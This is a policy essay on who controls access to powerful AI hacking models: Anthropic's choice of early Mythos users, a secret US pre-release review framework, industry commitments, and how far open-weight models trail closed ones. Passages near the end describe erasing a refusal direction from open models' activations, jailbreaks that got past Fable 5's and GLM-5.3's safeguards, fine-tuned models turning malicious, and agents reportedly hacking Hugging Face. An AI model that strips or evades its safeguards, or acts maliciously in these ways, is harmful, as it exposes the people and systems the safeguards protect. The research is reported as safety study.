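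These arrangements give the institutes information but little power. The companies agreed to them voluntarily, and neither institute is a regulator that could order Anthropic to admit a university or remove a careless partner. The institutes also need the companies' goodwill to test the next model, so one that published something very damaging might worry about losing access, though a company that cut off a government tester would attract suspicion.

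Anthropic's ledger offers a narrower check. For each flaw, it lists a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the one listed. Anthropic therefore can't quietly change a finding after listing its hash. But the hash doesn't show that an unpublished flaw is real or serious, so Schneier's complaint that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it is reasonable for those flaws.

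### Should a company choose who gets a dangerous tool?

Access to Mythos was commercially valuable, and Anthropic had an interest in who received it. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell its models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could improve their security products with a model that smaller competitors did not have. Anthropic had good reasons to include these companies, since billions of people depend on their software. But outsiders can't tell how much its business relationships influenced the choice, and a rejected competitor could not ask anyone independent to review the decision.

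The current rules are better because applicants can read what evidence they need. Anthropic still judges the evidence itself. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges the new application too. It can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

The best defence of Anthropic is that nobody else was ready to decide who should have access to Mythos. Twelve governments took nearly five years to get from a speech in Lausanne to a working treaty for CERN, and Anthropic thought it might have as little as six months. The US executive order on AI security came on 2 June, eight weeks after Glasswing began and, according to CyberScoop, hours after Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion. Anthropic also had to make some choice, because keeping Mythos to itself would have denied the model to every defender, and releasing it publicly would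 have given it to attackers on the first day.

This is a much better reason to restrict access for the first few months than to restrict it permanently. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and it can hardly treat each new version as a surprise. In April it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could publish the criteria for access and hear appeals, while companies kept the power to give a few defenders emergency access for a fixed period. It would need technical staff who could judge applications within days, and funding that did not come mainly from the companies it supervised.

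Handing the decision to the US government alone would reduce the influence of Anthropic's commercial interests, but foreign defenders would depend on American politics. This has already happened to some extent, when US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 and Anthropic restored it first for a set of American organisations.

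## The US government's review of unreleased models

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission when it chose the first users of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Over the following months, the US government began examining some frontier models before public release, a practice known as pre-release review, and helping to decide which organisations get them first.

Whether the state should be able to delay a model's release is a separate question from whether it should do so under rules that the public cannot read. A person could want the government to hold back a model that can hack into power stations and still object to officials doing so under a secret document.

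### From June to August

The government already tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. That spring the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

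On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A leaked draft that he had declined to sign would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, but the final order allows up to 30.

On 12 June, without waiting for the new process, the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version, only days earlier. Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

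Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go at first only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July the government cleared the models for wider release.

Officials sent AI companies 28 messages naming the trusted partners they had cleared for early access, according to an official index described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The names came from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence, so the companies probably proposed partners and officials approved them. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement and five weeks before the framework was ready. Officials were therefore choosing who could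 use the most powerful new models before any rules, public or secret, were finished.

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Staff went through it with companies the next day. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and at the end of that month the government formally refused to release it.

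| Episode | What the government did | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Barred foreign users after release | The export regulations, which set no threshold for a dangerous model |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Pressed OpenAI to start with vetted organisations | The executive order |
| Covered models since August | Reviews models and helps to choose partners, if the developer agrees | The executive order, but not the framework |

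### What section 3 of the order says

The full order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 deals with unreleased models.

It first tells the agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

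This test covers only hacking. Under the order, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider shift in federal policy, from making AI systems act on human values to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks. The AI Now Institute cites critics who similarly complain that, from what has leaked, the framework does not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

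Under the voluntary framework in Section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

The 30-day limit covers only the time between the government getting access to a model and the company's trusted partners getting it. If a company wants its partners to have a model on 1 October, it would give the government access on 1 September at the earliest. The public would get the model some time after the partners, and the order does not limit that wait. Delay matters commercially because even a month is a large part of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

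The government's access is meant to come with conditions on confidentiality, security and use. The order leaves the details to the agencies. These conditions matter because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, and it would find it useful to be the only outside user of a powerful hacking tool for a month. The conditions might forbid the NSA from using a model for its own operations during the review, but nobody outside the process can check.

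Section 3 ends by saying that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A later clause, similar to one in the Genesis Mission order, says that this order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under this order, but it could in theory release the model anyway.

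Other parts of the order are less controversial. One sets up a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, where agencies and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. This is a sensible response to the number of reports that overwhelmed open-source maintainers after Project Glasswing. Another directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The partners on Anthropic's early lists were mostly much bigger organisations.

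### Is it a licence?

Unlike a typical licensing system, the order neither requires a company to get permission before it acts nor provides a penalty for acting without permission.

Critics answer that the government got the same result through pressure. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto licensing system that companies could not opt out of, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. After the White House finished the framework, the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only.

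The order of events supports them. The government took Anthropic's best public model off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, agreed to restrict its own. OpenAI may have had other reasons to start slowly with GPT-5.6, but after seeing what happened to its rival, it could hardly treat a request from the same officials as optional. Once the government has shown once or twice that its threat is credible, companies will go along with later reviews, which will then look voluntary.

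The White House rejects this description. Its fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, stresses that the framework is voluntary and that the government is working with industry instead of regulating it. It also denies that the administration is "picking winners and losers". That denial became harder to believe once officials started approving lists of early users, because a company that gets a strong model a month before its competitors has an advantage over them.

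Some people who usually dislike regulation have given the order qualified support. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "a step in the right direction" but criticised its lack of clear criteria for which models it covers, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

#### The legal basis

An article in Just Security supports the view that the review is not a licence, though its argument may not help the government. It argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order. The administration would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing one that gave it the power, and the order cites no such law. Courts would quickly stop any licensing system that lacked this authority.

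This protects companies from a formal permit system. It protects them much less from informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. A company could sue if it refused and the government retaliated, but its model might no longer be at the frontier by the time the case ended. The company would also need to deal with the same officials over its next model.

The June controls were a formal action, but their legal basis looks weak. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls these rules a "strained fit" for a model's answers. The Commerce Department has said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The best legal fit would have been to put the models themselves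 on the department's list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

#### Should the state be able to delay a model?

The case for some power of this kind is strong. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital, most of the people who suffer are not the developer's customers, so the developer bears only part of the harm from releasing it too early. Intelligence agencies may also know about threats that a company does not. The alternative is the arrangement of April 2026, when one company with investors and business partners decided by itself who could use a dangerous tool.

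The public also seems open to slower development. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These results don't show that Americans trust officials to set the pace.

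The main drawbacks of the review are delays and lost customers. Stratfor warned that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. A foreign company that has built its products on an American model and suddenly loses access has a good reason to switch to one it can download and keep. Delays also affect defenders, since a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software.

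Officials can also use the power to delay a release to punish a developer. Transformer pointed out that the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether officials acted in June out of concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. It called the intervention the worst version of a licensing system, because officials stepped in after release, with no formal tests and no agreed threshold. The August framework should at least fix the timing, because a developer that learns of a problem before release can repair it without cutting off customers.

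Most of these objections concern how officials used the power. A law could let the government delay the release of a model above a stated level of danger for a fixed period, with written reasons and a fast appeal. Foreign competitors would still gain from any delay, but a company could check that officials were treating it like other companies.

### Who has read the framework

The companies that take part in the review know its details. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, as the AI Now Institute reported. Everyone else has to guess, including other companies, researchers and American allies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Regulators sometimes keep their methods from the companies they watch, but this secrecy is odd because the White House is keeping its rules from the public they are meant to protect.

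*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know in October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing could prevent developers from giving early access to the UK AI Security Institute, which has published some of the best independent evidence about Mythos. The public would then lose that source too.

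American test results have also become harder to get. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The article cites a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

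#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objects that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. It adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, so people should not simply trust the administration to act in good faith.

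Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government first produced 132 pages that revealed very little. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records and would not release any of them, even in part. It did have to list the records, and the list itself is informative.

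| Records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, the only record listed on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

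The rules for reviewing the most powerful AI models are seven pages long. The list does not include anything described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

#### How much of it needs to be secret?

The government claimed in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is plausible for some of the material. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Attackers who saw a list of organisations with early access to a strong model would know which hospitals and banks did not have it.

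Other parts of a review process would not help an attacker, such as how long officials may take, who makes the final decision, whether a company can appeal, and how the government must protect a model it borrows. Exam boards publish the syllabus and marking rules but keep the questions secret until the exam. The White House could similarly publish seven pages and keep the rest in a classified annex.

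Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked for something close to this in a letter to Trump on 9 September. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but insisted that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and working details. The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They all opposed the state using its power over AI under secret rules, though they would probably never agree on how much of that power it should have.

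Anthropic now discloses more about its gatekeeping than the US government does about its own. The government takes part in reviewing applications to the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Applicants can read the company's criteria, but not any that officials apply.

### Smaller developers and open models

A secret rule gives an advantage to companies that have seen it. A large developer that knows the threshold can plan a release date, warn its customers and hire staff for the review, while a small one that learns of the rule from the newspapers has to guess. ARI and the other signatories warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help them shape the rules in their own favour and would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. Stan (2026) made the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and noted that the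 White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

Businesses that do not build frontier models have also complained. Tom Chavez, whose firm founds and funds AI start-ups, and Arthur Rothrock, whose company makes AI software for litigation, both supported Protect Democracy's case and backed a court order to speed up disclosure (Chavez, 2026, *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*; Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). A company that builds on other people's models may lose months of work if a new model arrives late, or if a competitor is on the list of trusted partners and it is not.

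On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper open models would be exempt from the framework's review. This would help university laboratories and start-ups that could not spare staff for a government inspection. But the exemption is of little use while its terms are unpublished, because a start-up planning to spend $20 million on an open model cannot know whether that counts as "lower-cost", or whether the threshold will change before it finishes training.

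It also seems backwards at first, because the government could get Fable 5 withdrawn within days, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, open models are the ones to check before release.

The best argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. By the time an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, defenders have usually had a closed model of similar strength for some months. The leading open models also come from China, and a voluntary American review would not cover their developers. A strict rule would therefore mainly affect American open-source groups, which are further behind. The exemption makes sense as long as the gap lasts, and a published rule could set out what happens when it closes. For instance, it could exempt open models only if they score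 well below the best public model on the government's tests, whatever they cost to train.

### Congress and the courts

Congress could answer both questions with one law that grants a limited power to delay models and requires the government to publish the procedure. So far, Congress is deadlocked. Trump opposes legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

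Members of Congress who want to write a law need to know what the executive branch is already doing, as ARI pointed out in its letter to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The situation somewhat resembles 1944, when only a handful of lawmakers knew what they were funding at Oak Ridge. But this time the programme's existence is public, and Congress can hold hearings, subpoena the framework or attach conditions to the agencies' budgets.

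Protect Democracy's lawsuit tests only whether the government may keep the records secret, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling by 6 November. If the group won, the public could read the rules, but the rules would not change. Judges could rule on the government's power to delay models only if someone with a direct stake in a delayed model sued. The developers have the strongest claim, but they also have the most to lose by annoying the government.

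### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of several technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI took part. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described its main promises:

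- Each company will set up "robust internal controls". These should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into systems by accident.
- An independent outside auditor will assess whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board will evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The Accord has no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the whole enterprise. Under the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

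The audits could be the most useful part, because an auditor who can examine unreleased models and internal records would know far more than a journalist reading a safety report. But their usefulness depends heavily on who sees the results, which under the Accord go to the company's own directors. The directors can demand changes but also have a duty to shareholders. If the company can replace an auditor it finds too strict, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

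Recent events give reasons both to trust and to doubt the companies. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without any public order to do so. On the day of the signing, according to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without proper security checks. Even if a company sometimes halts its own releases, others may still need to step in when it does not. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

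Even a strict version of the Accord would leave the government's own review unchecked. The Accord's auditors examine whether a company controls its models, but not whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly, whether officials favoured a friendly company's customers, or whether the government looked after the models it borrowed. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances could check these things without publishing any secrets.

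### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. A few days earlier he had told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had left the commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, off his 29 September list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

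According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. This is a much wider group than the companies that saw the framework in August. But consulting people does not give them any power over a decision, and they can't say much about a review process they are not allowed to read.

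Clayton would also be an awkward choice to check that process because his job is to coordinate the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered. The trade commission's chairman is better placed to ask whether early access gives some companies an unfair advantage. To do that properly, the force would need to see the 28 messages naming trusted partners and hear from companies not on the lists.

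## Models whose weights anyone can download

Most of the leading open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen, fall outside the US review because they come from Chinese companies. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) counted almost two million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. On that site, 1% of the models account for 99% of the downloads.

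### What a release permits and what it ends

A released model is a set of files containing its weights. A user can copy them onto suitable chips and run the model offline with free software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at one byte per weight it would fit on five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university department could own that many chips, and a criminal could rent them.

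A hospital that runs a model privately can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. Users can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, perhaps for a language that its developer ignored. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer can't change or retire a model that someone else is running. Foreign users of Claude Fable 5 lacked this protection when US export controls cut them off in June.

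A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. It can no longer watch for misuse, close accounts or fix a newly discovered jailbreak for every user at once. It can publish a safer version, but malicious users have good reason to keep the old one, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.

Any protection that remains after a model's release has to be in its weights. The usual kind, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is easy to remove. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations of 13 open models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a list of numbers that can be pictured as a direction.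 When they erased that direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing. This takes no extra training, and a user can make the change permanent by editing the weights.

### Open weights and fully open projects

Weights let people run and alter a model, but they don't show how the developer made it. Many companies still call such models "open source", a term borrowed from software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed description of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement. Nvidia's Nemotron models come closer, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data, according to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

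A few projects publish everything. The best known is probably OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. A public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of a model it trained on public supercomputers. The Marin project does its work in public from the start, and outsiders can propose changes as they would to open-source software.

In most other projects, outsiders contribute only after the developer has finished the model. An earlier exception was the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 people from 66 countries built the model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The project worked much like CERN, with a shared machine and a very large team. But fully open projects have not produced a frontier model, and public programmes such as NAIRR are too small to pay for one.

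Publishing the training data makes some research possible. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues described in 2025, takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds word-for-word matches in the model's training data within seconds. Someone who doubts a claim in the answer can see whether the model might have learned it from an unreliable website. Nobody outside Moonshot could build the same tool for Kimi without Kimi's training data.

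Once a model's weights are public, releasing its training data and code probably adds little to the immediate danger, because an attacker mainly needs the weights. But the data and code could help a rival build the next model, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them secret.

### What research needs the weights

Some important safety research needs only structured access. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained several models to write insecure code and found that some of them then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. One of these models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers fine-tuned through a service OpenAI offered its customers, without having the model's weights.

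Finding out why this happened required access to a model's internals, which a service that returns only text does not provide. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and found a direction in its activations associated with the bad behaviour. Removing that direction also reduced the behaviour in versions of the model that they had trained on different harmful data, which suggests that these versions had gone wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's own researchers looked inside GPT-4o for the cause that year, but outsiders could not repeat their work.

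A third study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tested whether removing text about dual-use biology from the training data could make open releases safer. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, then simulated an attack by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this further training much better than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

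Structured access could not have replaced the weights in this study, because the question was what an attacker could do with them. A company could in principle let outsiders make such changes on its own machines, but it would have to agree to each experiment. It could also retire the model before anyone repeated the work. But closed models may differ from the open ones in these studies, so Seger and colleagues recommended giving researchers and auditors special access to models too dangerous to release.

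### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No open model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

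*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and the test's questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore understate the lag.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much less an open model can do. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It found a lag of about 4.4 months and estimated that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla also estimated that open models are improving faster. Epoch AI, by contrast, found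 that the average lag had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

Open models seem to be further behind at hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the network attack. Its successor, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Epoch AI, October).

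| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### How much danger a release adds

The debate of 2023 and 2024 was largely about future models. Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source software had mostly helped defenders, but expected highly capable AI models to favour attackers. They argued that flaws in a model are harder to repair than software bugs, which programmers can usually fix once they find them, and that nobody can make users install the repaired model. They acknowledged that existing models had arguably not reached the most dangerous level.

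*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The paper found that existing studies were not good enough to measure it. Marginal risk is the right standard because a model that repeats a textbook adds very little danger, even if the textbook is alarming.

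OpenAI applied a version of this test before it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. On that evidence the release added little risk, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

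Tests in 2026 found much stronger hacking abilities. In July, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On a set of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

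One of the ten attempts succeeded completely, which the average does not show. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures. Still, repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable Claude models.

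GLM-5.3 went further, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular and Epoch AI also found that the model could carry out serious attacks.

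A comparison of open and closed models therefore has to include safeguards. An open model can be six months behind and still be the best hacking tool a criminal can get, if the stronger models refuse to help and their owners watch for misuse. The open model adds less danger if criminals can jailbreak a closed one, as Amazon reportedly jailbroke Fable 5, but they can keep using a downloaded model, while a jailbreak may stop working the next day.

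There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. These results show that the safeguards are weak, but not how much the answers would help someone make a weapon. They would still need materials and laboratory skills, whereas a hacker can do nearly everything with a computer.

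### What the lag means for a head start

A company that restricts a model to give defenders time relies on the lag before an open equivalent appears. Suppose the equivalent arrives 180 days after the company finishes the model, and internal tests and government review take the first 30 days. Defenders then have 150 days. If they take 30 days to find a flaw, 30 to check and report it, 14 to write a patch and 30 to get users to install it, they finish in 104 days, with 46 left.

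But if the report waits in a volunteer's queue for 60 days, users get the patch two weeks after attackers get the open model. If the lag is only 90 days, defenders have 60 days, which is too few even without a queue. The restriction could therefore work well for a large browser company but fail for a small open-source project.

Claude Mythos's actual head start was close to the one in this example. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Barry's estimate is at the short end of that range.

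*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made the debate about restricting access irrelevant. That conclusion was premature, because the best open model at the time was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models in CAISI's tests. By September the argument was much stronger. Restrictions can still limit who can use the abilities that only the newest closed models have, but a company should probably relax them for each ability that open models acquire.

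Z.ai used a similar argument against the whole arrangement. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai has a commercial interest in saying so, but these are the groups that Project Glasswing served least well.

Open models also give defenders less time to get each fix to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used Firefox's published fixes to build attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who merely opened a web page. After experiments costing more than $100,000, each attack cost about $1,000 and took 12 to 48 hours to build. Firefox now sends out updates every week, which is fast for most software but slower than these attacks.

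The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported and Mozilla fixed in October. They spent about as much on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is a small but useful piece of secrecy in open-source software.

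### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can copy that too. This is often much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

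Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios. Such claims are hard to prove from outside because models can resemble one another for innocent reasons. Developers train them on many of the same websites, which now contain a lot of AI-written text.

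On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

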